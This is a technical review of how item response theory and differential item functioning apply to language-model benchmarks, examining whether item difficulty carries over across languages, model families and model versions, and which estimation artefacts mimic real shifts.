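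The regression also misses shifts that matter. Cichrová and colleagues tested the 0.035 threshold on simulated data and found that it put only 27% of items with uniform DIF in the right size category. In large samples, even a difficulty shift of 0.8 logits usually counted as negligible. They propose a threshold of 0.010 instead. They studied Nagelkerke's R², the version for which earlier researchers set the 0.035 threshold. McFadden's version usually gives smaller values, which makes the same threshold even stricter. The chatbot study also aimed for about ten people per chatbot run, which limits how much the group term can improve the overall fit. By a rough calculation that ignores differences in ability, an item that half the students pass would reach 0.035 only if chatbots passed it about 86% or 14% of the time, a shift of 1.8 logits.

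Chemistry item 20 also shows that an unflagged item can still be unstable. Every chatbot run answered it correctly, compared with only 55% of students, yet neither method flagged it, possibly because the estimated odds ratio becomes infinite when one group never fails, which standard software handles badly.

### What the chatbots' results can represent

As in the algebra study, repeated runs of one model are not independent test-takers, and this pool contained only six models. If half of all comparable chatbots would pass an item, a sample of six would typically miss the true rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 120 independent chatbots. The false-alarm check does not cover this problem, because its stand-ins were 60 different people. Six people, each copied ten times, would have been a closer match. (The number of runs is itself unclear. The published chemistry scores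 fit 96 runs, not the 120 that the paper describes.)

Because the study pools the model families, an item that OpenAI's models fail and Google's pass can look neutral in the combined group, so the results don't show whether the families agree with each other. The pool also mixes older and newer chatbots, whose scores formed two separate clusters. The researchers acknowledge that this may weaken the matching, and they suggest that the newer models may have seen some of the items in training.

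The experts' explanations are best treated as hypotheses, because the experts knew which group each item favoured before they reviewed it and did not examine unflagged items for comparison. Their account of multi-step problems is also not fully consistent. They cite long calculations as a weakness of the chatbots on item 14, but item 16 also involves several steps and strongly favoured the chatbots. Their point about diagrams is more plausible. Both tests contained figures, so a chatbot that knew the chemistry could still fail an item by misreading an image in the PDF. A text version of the same item might rank quite differently in difficulty.

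### The same items in different languages

Dhar and colleagues used a DIF test with many more independent test-takers, but they compared languages rather than kinds of test-taker. They tested 103 models in seven languages on the 250 mathematics problems known as MGSM and the 400 multiple-choice questions of Global MMLU, which cover six broad subject areas. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

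The researchers used anchor items instead of a rest score, which would not work well here because a model may be worse at Telugu than at English. For MGSM, they chose the 63 problems whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages and used them to estimate how much harder each language was overall. They subtracted that amount from the difficulty of each of the other 187 problems and tested whether the remaining shift from English was larger than noise would explain. They also corrected for running many tests. For Global MMLU, they followed the same procedure within each subject area.

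| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items flagged, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of shift, all tested items | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |
| Average rank correlation of item difficulties between languages | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The average shifts are about twice the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a large shift, even though they include items that the test did not flag. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points among flagged items. Noise contributes to the averages because they ignore the direction of each shift, so random errors don't cancel. But with about 100 models, noise alone would produce an average of only about 0.3 logits for items of medium difficulty.

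The 48.3% applies only to the less stable three-quarters of the mathematics problems, because the researchers had set aside the most stable quarter as anchors. It amounts to about 90 problems per language, or 36% of the full set. Swahili substantially raises the average for Global MMLU. The test flagged 69% of items in Swahili, compared with 21% to 27% in each of the other five languages.

### Why so many shifts can leave an order partly intact

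A DIF test looks only at the size of a shift, while a rank correlation also depends on how widely the items are spaced. If difficulties have the same spread in both languages, the correlation between them is

1 − d² / (2 × s²)

where d is the standard deviation of the shifts and s is the standard deviation of the difficulties. An average shift of 1.14 logits corresponds to a d of about 1.4 if the shifts follow a bell curve. If the items' difficulties also have a standard deviation of 1.4 logits, the correlation is 0.5, about what the study found. If the same shifts occurred in a test with a standard deviation of 3 logits, the correlation would be 0.89. The test would flag many items in both cases.

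A wider spread of difficulties could also explain an odd result in Global MMLU. Science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest share of flagged items of any subject area (45%), yet difficulty orders were more stable in the science areas, which also include medicine, than in the other subjects. The average rank correlation between languages was 0.59 for the science areas and 0.49 for the others.

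Dhar and colleagues also report two much higher correlations, 0.949 for MGSM and 0.877 for Global MMLU, as evidence that difficulty estimates from the one-parameter (Rasch) model transfer well. These are correlations between rankings of models, not items. The researchers estimated item difficulties in one language from 80% of the models and used them to select the most informative half of the items. They then ranked the remaining 20% of models by their scores on that half in another language, and compared this ranking with the one from the full test in that language.

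A random half of the mathematics problems gives a correlation of about 0.96, so using difficulties from another language had no benefit there. On Global MMLU, a random half gives about 0.70, so the correlation of 0.877 is evidence that some useful information about difficulty carried over between languages.

Rankings of this kind can stay stable even when item difficulties change a great deal. If translation into Thai makes a problem one logit harder, it does so for every model tested in Thai, and their scores fall together. With DIF between model families, an item that is harder for only one family lowers only that family's scores. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that two developers' models can share a scale. The study also split its pool by model, not by family, so it did not test whether difficulties carry over to a family absent from the calibration set.

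### Assuming that translation changes nothing

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied whether language models have better access to local knowledge, such as customs or law, in the local language or in English. They fitted a Rasch model that makes the assumption Dhar and colleagues tested, that each question has the same difficulty in every language. Any difference between languages therefore counts as a difference in the language models' ability. This does little harm if translation makes some items harder and others easier by similar amounts, because an ability estimate averages over many items. If translation makes most items harder, the extra difficulty lowers the ability estimate.

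The study covered 13 languages and about 80 models. On questions that needed no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability was on average 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. On questions about local culture, the gap was much smaller, and models sometimes did better in the local language. The difference between the two gaps favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations in the main comparison. It averages about 0.75 logits across the languages, calculated from the published figures. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a local-language advantage in access to knowledge, which the models' weaker command of the language usually hides.

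Translation could also explain this result. The culture-neutral questions came from Global MMLU, which translated them from English. The cultural questions came from local sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The models therefore did relatively better on each set in its original language. If translation in either direction makes a question about 0.38 logits harder, it lowers the local language's result relative to English on the neutral questions and raises it on the cultural ones. That would account for the whole 0.75 logits without any difference in access to knowledge.

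Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions and kept only the good ones, which makes a large translation penalty less likely. Dhar and colleagues found that typical items shifted by much more than 0.38 logits, but their averages ignore the direction of the shifts, so they do not show whether translation makes items harder overall. A DIF test on the same answers could not show this either, because it cannot detect a shift that all the items share.

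## Whether difficulty carries over from one model family to another

Most tests of whether difficulty carries over between developers' models are indirect. Researchers estimate item difficulties from some model families, then use those estimates to test models from other families.

### Ranking new families with borrowed difficulties

In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) used adaptive testing, in which a program picks each item based on the model's results so far, to rank models with fewer items. They estimated item difficulties from 14 OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models, then ranked three models from other families, which were Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The items asked models to summarize, translate, answer questions and detect personal information. Outputs were scored between 0 and 1 instead of being marked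 right or wrong, but difficulty works much as it does in the Rasch model. An item has a difficulty of 0 if the 14 models averaged 0.5 on it, and a lower average means a higher difficulty.

The researchers aimed to reproduce the full dataset's ranking of models using about 20 items per model. They compared adaptive testing with random items and with a fixed subset of the items that had best separated strong from weak calibration models. They scored each method by Kendall's correlation, which equals one minus twice the share of model pairs in the wrong order.

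| Measure | Random items | Fixed subset | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical summaries, word overlap | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Biomedical summaries, similarity of meaning | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Biomedical summaries, reading level | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Government report summaries, word overlap | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Translation, word overlap | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Translation, learned quality score | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
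| Personal information, accuracy | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA, similarity of meaning | 0.37 | −0.33 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA, AI judge | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Balkır and colleagues conclude that difficulty transfers across families, so an item that is hard for Llama models tends to be hard for Qwen or Nova models too. One comparison supports this. Adaptive testing averaged 0.75 in their main experiment, where the calibration set could include models closely related to those being tested, and excluding the related models did not visibly worsen the results.

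On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the fixed subset put two of the three pairs of models in the wrong order, which is less severe than the roughly reverse order the researchers describe. Three models have only six possible rankings, so Kendall's correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. Other figures in the table differ from these because they are averages over repeated runs. A random guess gets the order exactly right one time in six and scores −0.33 or worse half the time. The misordered pairs may also have been nearly tied. On the similarity measure, all the models in the study scored within 0.7% of each other, and in the main experiment 73% of pairs were statistical ties even on the full data.

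The averages are also closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.76 means that 88% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.58 means 79%. Randomly chosen items, which require no difficulty estimates, already recovered most of the ranking.

Recovering a ranking is also a lenient test of whether item difficulty carries over. Suppose every item's difficulty shifts at random for each new family, with a standard deviation of one logit, which is well above the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a large shift. Over 20 items the shifts mostly cancel, adding an error of only about 0.32 logits (the square root of 2/20) to the estimated gap between two models. If the true gap is one logit, the estimated order will almost always be correct. A shift that affects all three new families equally does not change their ranking, just as a harder translation lowered all the models' scores together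 in the study by Dhar and colleagues. An analyst who links two tests through five or ten anchor items needs the distance between models as well as their order, and the shifts cancel less over so few items.

Larger experiments of this type leave the same gap. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. They estimated item properties from 55 models, then applied those fixed estimates to the other 10. From a new model's answers to just 16 items, they could predict its average scores on 112 other tasks with a mean error below 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that much of what is estimated about items from one set of models applies to another. But the models were split at random and came from only 26 organisations, so many of the new models will have had related models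 among the 55. The method also estimates several abilities for each model, and it predicted better than a version with only one. With several abilities, two models can find the same items hard in different orders, so the method's success doesn't imply that all models share a single order.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports a small result on tests of AI agents, which are closer in form to many tests of dangerous capabilities. It used Anthropic's Claude models as trial test-takers while building the tests, then gave 552 tasks to two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 1.6 to 8.9 points. Tests tuned on one family could therefore distinguish a newer model of another family from its predecessor. With two models there were only two possible rankings, though, and a generally better model would score higher on most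 sets of tasks of suitable difficulty.

### Whether different developers' models fail together

If models from different developers fail the same items, they share at least part of a difficulty order. This inference doesn't require ranking the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult exam questions, and found 160 that all 37 failed. Chance can't explain that number, because even if every model had failed 80% of the questions, independent failures would have produced only about three such cases. Some of the shared failures came from flawed questions, where the models agreed with each other and the official answer was wrong. Universal failures also show agreement only at the hardest end of the order, where agreement is easiest to get.

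The better-known *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions both get wrong, rather than whether the same questions are hard for both. Pairs drawn from 349 models on one leaderboard agreed on 42% of these questions, against 13% for random choices. Pairs drawn from 71 models on another agreed on 60%, against 33%. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, so most of the agreement does not depend on a shared developer. More accurate models agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures.

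This agreement is striking, but it doesn't measure difficulty. Suppose two models each fail a fifth of the items and have only one failure in common. If they choose the same wrong option on that item, their agreement on shared failures is 100%, even though their difficulty orders have little to do with each other. Kim and colleagues show that the same wrong options attract many models. That makes a shared difficulty order more plausible, since an item with an attractive wrong option should be hard for every model that option attracts, but researchers still need to measure how much the models' failures overlap.

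*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) seems to come closer, and it uses commercial models. It compares forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The three models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper calls them "a single oracle with noise". Much of that correlation is built into the measure, because each model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. For example, two forecasters might both answer about 50% on events that have an even chance of happening, with independent random slips of about 15 points. Both would be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors would correlate at about 0.92 even though they have no mistakes in common. The published figures therefore do not settle how similar the three models' weaknesses are.

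Two studies of human and model difficulty also contain evidence about families. The Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models that Säuberli and colleagues gave school exams resembled each other far more than they resembled students. The college algebra results of Liu and colleagues are more mixed. If one order of items has a rank correlation of a with some reference order, and another has b, the correlation between the two must lie between

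a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)) and a × b + √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

On the same 20 items, the difficulty order from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.87 with the students' order and the order from Meta's Llama 2 at −0.07, so the two models' orders could correlate at 0.43 at most. Cohere's Command R Plus correlated at 0.72 with the students, so its correlation with GPT-3.5 must have been at least 0.28. GPT-3.5's order therefore agreed to some extent with Command R Plus's but could not have agreed closely with Llama 2's. These limits would change with a different set of 20 items.

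### A direct test between named families

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) between named model families are rare. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, ran the most thorough one. Of the closest earlier works they list, only a Stanford student's course project on Llama and Qwen models also fully adjusts for ability.

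Zheng and Yang compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five public tests, using published answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models per test. They first used a statistical model that ignores family labels and predicts each model's chance of answering each item correctly from several abilities. They then estimated how far each family's results on each item departed from the prediction. Because some departures will be noise, they split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves and repeated the estimation in each.

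The family differences in item difficulty recurred across the two halves, with a rank correlation between 0.31 and 0.59, depending on the test. Among the fifth of items with the largest differences in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Family-specific difficulty is therefore real, but any single estimate of it is very noisy.

To test whether this affects scores, Zheng and Yang kept only the half of the items whose difficulty differed least between families and ranked the models again. They preserved the mix of subjects and of easy and hard items. They chose the items using models from half of the uploaders and ranked the models from the other half. Overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between models of different families reversed. Rankings changed more among models whose scores on all the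 items were within one percentage point of each other.

| Test | Correlation of family differences between halves | Near ties reversed by the more stable items | Near ties reversed by random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.41 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 0.59 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.50 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.31 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
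| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.47 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Ranking the models at random would reverse 50% of near ties, so on MMLU-Pro the more stable items are almost useless for telling which of two nearly tied models had the higher full score. On WinoGrande, the more stable items reversed no more near ties than random items did, although family differences were as repeatable there as on the other benchmarks. No family gained consistently from the change of items. Llama models, for instance, lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande.

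The statistical model includes several abilities, which can absorb broad differences between families, and this affects how far these numbers apply to a link. If Qwen models are generally better at mathematics than their other results suggest, the statistical model counts this as a difference in ability, not as DIF. On a single scale, the same difference would make mathematics items look easier for Qwen, so the shifts would probably be larger than the ones Zheng and Yang measured.

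The thousands of models from five families must be mostly users' modified copies of a much smaller number of originals. Copies of one Llama release could easily end up in both halves, and an item on which that release is weak would then look like a stable weakness of the family. The effect on near ties persisted when the researchers excluded models whose names marked them as merged or adapted, but names don't always show which original a model came from. The more stable items also reversed near ties within a family, about 10 percentage points more often than random items did on four of the five tests. Some of the instability is therefore unrelated to family, although the excess was larger between families, at 17 to 29 points.

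Zheng and Yang found no explanation in the items' content for large differences in difficulty between model families. They had two language models label 250 items with such differences and 250 matched controls on ten yes-or-no features, without indicating which group each item belonged to. No feature was reliably more common in either group, so there is no simple rule yet for identifying items with large differences in advance.

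### Changes between versions of one model

If item difficulty were a property of a model family, it should at least stay similar from one version to the next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model 50 times on 900 items covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following. They counted an item as changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the move was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. When they shuffled the version labels, the procedure produced essentially no false changes.

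| Upgrade | Items | Change in average score | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
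| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Some pass rates rose between versions while others fell, which rules out fixed item difficulties. In the Rasch model, a more able system has a better chance on every item, and the same is true in the two-parameter model as long as discriminations are positive. If difficulties were fixed, an upgrade could therefore raise all the pass rates or lower them all, but not raise some and lower others. A change of 20 percentage points corresponds to at least 0.8 logits, and more when the pass rate starts near 0% or 100%. On that scale, between 12% and 24% of the items moved by more than the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a large shift between successive versions of a single product.

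Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' pass rates still had room to change. On MMLU-Pro, far fewer pass rates could have changed, because only 2 of 30 trial items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. Some of the decline in instruction-following is due to formatting. With a grader that tolerates small differences in layout, the drop of 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks to 0.04 points.

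*AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 26 physics questions about reading graphs. The average score rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5, and the score on one item rose from 1.6% to 100%. On another item the score fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers.

For a link, it matters more whether different families drift in the same direction, since a common drift would do little harm. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using small versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. By Cacioli's count, 21% of the items changed reliably for Llama and 28% for Qwen, again in both directions.

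The Llama figure is doubtful. Cacioli's rule uses one margin of error for all items, and for Llama it treats a change of two answers in ten as reliable. An item whose chance of success stayed at 50% would change that much about half the time. The published Llama counts are also inconsistent, with 426 changed items in one place and 591 in another. Counting only the changed items that moved by at least four answers in ten leaves about 15% of all items for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

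Cacioli's more useful finding is that the changes in the two families were almost unrelated. Across the 431 items that could show a change in both, the correlation was 0.11, and it stays below about 0.2 even with a generous allowance for noise. Llama got worse at physics, while Qwen got worse at law. Two developers' models could therefore agree closely this year on how difficult a set of anchor items is, then diverge as each developer updates its own, without any sign of this in the average scores. Two pairs of small models are not much to generalise from, but the large swings among OpenAI's current models make it unlikely that scale alone removes the problem.

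### Discrimination is a separate question

Nearly all of this evidence concerns difficulty. Linking with the two-parameter model also requires each item's discrimination to carry over, and the best-known evidence on that is older. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, used 70 models of the time and 13 tests. They measured an item's discrimination as the correlation between models' results on that item and their overall scores. They then compared each item's discrimination between two groups of models, split either at random or by strength, with the 14 best held out.

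With the random division, an item's discrimination in one group was clearly related to its discrimination in the other. With the division by strength, items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones. Many items were informative in only one group, either because all the weaker models failed them or because all the stronger models passed them. Madaan and colleagues also tried removing the items that discriminated worst among the weaker models, up to 20% of the total. This made the stronger models' scores slightly more precise but shifted their averages, and the researchers advised against relying on such methods.

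That is a reason for caution when choosing items, but it does not show that discrimination in the IRT sense is unstable. An item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 separates models with abilities between −1 and 1 well. Models with abilities between 3 and 5 all pass it more than 99% of the time, so the item's correlation with their overall scores drops to nearly zero. This happens because the stronger models are outside the range in which the item is informative, even though its IRT parameters have not changed.

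The same limit applies to the hardest items. If every calibration model fails an item, the answers show only that it is too hard for all of them. The Rasch model then has no finite estimate of the item's difficulty, and cannot be used to predict which of two such items a stronger model will solve first.

In a section titled "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs", Madaan and colleagues separately tested IRT using 100 items per benchmark that an earlier project, tinyBenchmarks, had selected with an IRT-based method. For large models, average scores on these items were fairly close to the full results. Comparisons between models were less reliable, and in the worst case 12% of them reversed.

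Most of the added spread in scores may come from shortening the test. When HellaSwag was cut from 10,042 items to 100, the spread of scores among ten models that differed only in their random starting values grew from 0.21 to 2.06 percentage points. That is almost exactly the roughly tenfold increase in sampling noise expected from a cut of this size, however the items are chosen. On the other two tests, the spread grew by less than the shortening alone would predict. The experiment is a fair objection to ranking close competitors on 100 items, but weak evidence against the item parameters.

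The results for the fixed subset in the study by Balkır and colleagues are similarly hard to interpret. The subset's items were chosen by their correlation with the calibration models' overall scores, so its poor results on TruthfulQA are evidence about whether discrimination carries over, while the better results of adaptive testing are evidence about difficulty. That contrast fits the view that difficulty carries over better than discrimination. But it rests on three models, some of which may have been almost tied on those measures, and the fixed subset did better than adaptive testing on three of the nine measures.

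Zheng and Yang repeated their analysis with random items matched to the stable ones on discrimination. The stable items still reversed 14 to 24 percentage points more near ties than the random items on four of the five tests. Differences in discrimination between the two sets therefore don't explain the family effects, which leaves shifts in difficulty as the likelier source. But neither this study nor that of Balkır and colleagues estimated discriminations separately for each family. Zheng and Yang's statistical model lets only an item's difficulty vary by family, and Balkır and colleagues use a single discrimination for all items. The evidence on difficulty gives a rough picture of a broadly shared order with repeatable exceptions, but an analyst who links two developers' tests with the two-parameter model has to assume that discriminations carry over.

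## When an apparent shift is an artefact, and what causes real ones

Two families' difficulty estimates can differ even when the items are equally hard for both. Small samples, duplicated models and unsuitable statistical models all produce such differences, so an analyst has to rule them out before looking for a cause in the items or the models' training.

### Too few models

Simulations show how large these errors can get, because researchers set the true difficulties and can compare the estimates with them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions. They took item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, generated answers under three IRT models, and tried to recover the original values with four estimation tools. These were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution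 of abilities; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network.

The classical tools were sometimes infeasible on large benchmarks. The computation needed for Monte Carlo sampling, for instance, grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, as *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) explains. A two-parameter model of a 14,000-item test has 28,000 unknowns for the items alone. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when models were few or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

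With n independent models, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 2/√n logits, and the error in the difference between two families of n models each is √2 times as large. With 12 models per family, that error is at least 0.82 logits, which exceeds the Educational Testing Service's threshold for a large shift (0.64). With 100 per family, the minimum is about 0.28. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found the same square-root rule in simulations of the two-parameter model, so halving the error takes four times as many distinct models.

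Noise does more damage when analysts select items by their estimates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the two-parameter model to tests of whether models respond safely to harmful requests. Over ten random splits, the 25 most discriminating items kept on average only 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Items at the top of a noisy ranking are there partly by luck, so their estimates tend to fall when they are measured again. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards more typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%. If the comparison had been between two model families, the drop without priors would have looked as though discrimination did not carry over from one family to the other.

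Gaps in the range of abilities cause a different error. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items from the answers of just 12 models, eight strong and four weak. Suppose the weak models have abilities near −1 and the strong ones near 3, and an item separates them perfectly. Any difficulty between about 0 and 2 fits those answers well, so the estimate depends largely on the estimation method. On the 400 items selected as most discriminating, the strong models' scores had essentially no variance, so the items only separated the two groups. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) proposes an IRT model that allows clustered abilities instead of forcing them into a bell curve, but no IRT model can precisely locate an item's difficulty within a gap that contains no test-takers.

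A parameter-recovery check can show how much error to expect. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits an IRT model, treats the estimates as true, generates new answers from them, refits the model and compares the two sets of values. To adapt this to two families, an analyst would generate both families' answers from the same difficulties. Any shifts between the families in the refitted values would then be noise, and only larger shifts in the real data would count. Zeinfeld and colleagues' reruns with people in place of chatbots served a similar purpose. But the simulated check assumes that models answer independently, so it misses the errors that copies cause.

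### Copies counted as separate models

The modified copies that complicated Zheng and Yang's results are common on public leaderboards. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from 1,000 leaderboard entries. Those entries represented 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and just 50 combinations of base family and size.

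Copies of one Llama model tend to fail the same items, so a second copy adds little information. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n entries form equal groups of m, and answers to an item correlate at r within a group, the entries are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 1,000 entries in 50 groups with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 95. An analyst who treats all 1,000 as independent will understate the standard errors by a factor of about 3.2, and the quirks of a few base models will look statistically significant.

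Paquin and Jain acknowledge that redundancy inflates significance but consider it harmless for item difficulties, which correlated at 0.992 between two random halves of the pool. That correlation doesn't show redundancy is harmless, because both halves contain copies of the same base models, as Zheng and Yang's may have. Paquin and Jain's comparison of older and newer models avoids most of this overlap. Difficulties estimated from 99 older entries in the Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families correlated at 0.832 with those from 606 newer entries, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. If noise were the only source of disagreement, the correlation would have been 0.967, so the correlation corrected for noise is about 0.86.

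The audit also tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between families. Compared with Llama models of similar ability, Solar models showed at least moderate DIF on 45% of items, Mixtral models on 43% and Yi models on 30%. Each of these families descends from only a few base models, so the results may reflect individual models more than family-wide traits.

A pool can also look stable because new models make up so little of it. *RIDE* added five models to its original 35, refitted the difficulties, and found a rank correlation of 1.00 with the old ones (0.995 by Kendall's measure). The paper concludes that its estimates are robust. But the original models still supplied 35 of the 40 answers to each item. Even if the five new models had found an entirely unrelated set of items hard, with the same spread of pass rates, the old and new pass rates would have correlated at

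35 / √(35² + 5²) = 0.99

All five new models also came from developers already in the pool. *RIDE*'s main estimates used 400 synthetic test-takers generated from the original models' answers. If the refits kept these test-takers, the new models made up about 1% of the total. Leaving out a whole family and estimating item difficulties separately for it would be a much stronger test.

The synthetic answers may also have created spurious differences. *RIDE* describes two problems that 13 of the 35 models solved, but whose estimated difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778, and attributes the gap to stronger models having solved the first. With complete data, the Rasch model ranks items by failure rate alone, so the 0.18-logit gap must have another source, most likely the synthetic answers or imprecise fitting.

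### Items that nearly every model passes or fails

Difficulty estimates become unstable well before an item reaches a pass rate of 0% or 100%. Among 100 models of similar ability, an item's estimated difficulty moves by 0.04 logits when the number of passes goes from 50 to 51, but by 0.70 logits when it goes from 98 to 99. One model's mistake can therefore look like a large shift in difficulty. If all the models pass, software that uses a prior still returns a finite difficulty, but the prior largely determines its value.

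The two-parameter model has a related problem with items on which success is almost unrelated to ability. Software often estimates a slope and an intercept for each item, then divides the intercept by the slope and reverses the sign to get the difficulty. With an intercept of −0.5, a slope of 0.1 gives a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 0.05 gives 10. Yet with either slope, a model of average ability has a predicted pass rate of about 38%.

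Even with a large pool of models, some items' difficulty can't be estimated. Takayama and Shimizu applied the two-parameter model to about 6,500 leaderboard entries, and 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 items (26%) had a slope of zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. The share was 3% in high school government and politics but 58% in college mathematics. For items with slopes just above zero, differences between two families' difficulty orders would mostly be noise.

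### Guessing

Random guessing gives a model a 25% chance of success on a question with four options. The Rasch and two-parameter models don't account for this floor, so they underestimate the differences in difficulty between hard items for weak models. Suppose two items have true difficulties of 0 and 2, and every model guesses at random when it can't solve an item. A family of ability −2 passes them 34% and 26% of the time, and a family of ability 1 passes them 80% and 45% of the time. A separate Rasch analysis of each family would put the items about 0.4 logits apart for the weak family and 1.6 logits apart for the strong one, although their true difficulties are the same for both.

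Paquin and Jain found an effect of this kind in their own results. They measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as science and mathematics questions required longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy seemed to fall more steeply for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. They then simulated answers with a 25% guessing floor and no such difference between models, and the same procedure gave a correlation of −0.90. Among the stronger half of the models, the floor accounted for only about 30% of the correlation. When they included the floor in the IRT model, a small effect remained, of 0.086 logits per standard deviation of reasoning depth per unit of ability.

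Guessing may also explain part of the disagreement between older and newer models in the audit, since the older group includes Pythia models, which score close to chance on MMLU.

### Items that need a second ability

Some shifts are real, meaning more careful estimation would not remove them. The simplest cause is an item that draws on two abilities when the analysis allows for only one.

Suppose a chemistry test has text items, which require only chemistry, and diagram items, which draw equally on chemistry and on reading diagrams:

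log-odds on a text item = chemistry

log-odds on a diagram item = 0.5 × chemistry + 0.5 × diagram reading

Family X has an ability of 1 in both chemistry and diagram reading, and passes both text items and diagram items 73% of the time. Family Y has the same ability in chemistry but −1 in diagram reading, so it passes text items 73% of the time and diagram items 50% of the time. An analyst who matches the families on text items will conclude that diagram items are one logit harder for Y. The items' properties are the same for both families, and only the diagram-reading ability differs.

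The mix of items in a test affects which ones appear to shift. If half the items have diagrams, Y's estimated overall ability is about half a logit lower. Text items then look about half a logit too easy for Y, and diagram items about half a logit too hard.

Paquin and Jain fitted a model of this type to MMLU, with one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for everything else. It predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability did, but the two abilities correlated at 0.965, and for 83.5% of models they differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. Qwen2-72B was an exception, with a STEM ability 0.88 standard deviations above its other ability. On a single scale, STEM items with a discrimination of 1 would look nearly 0.9 logits easier for Qwen2-72B, relative to other items, than for a model whose two abilities are equal.

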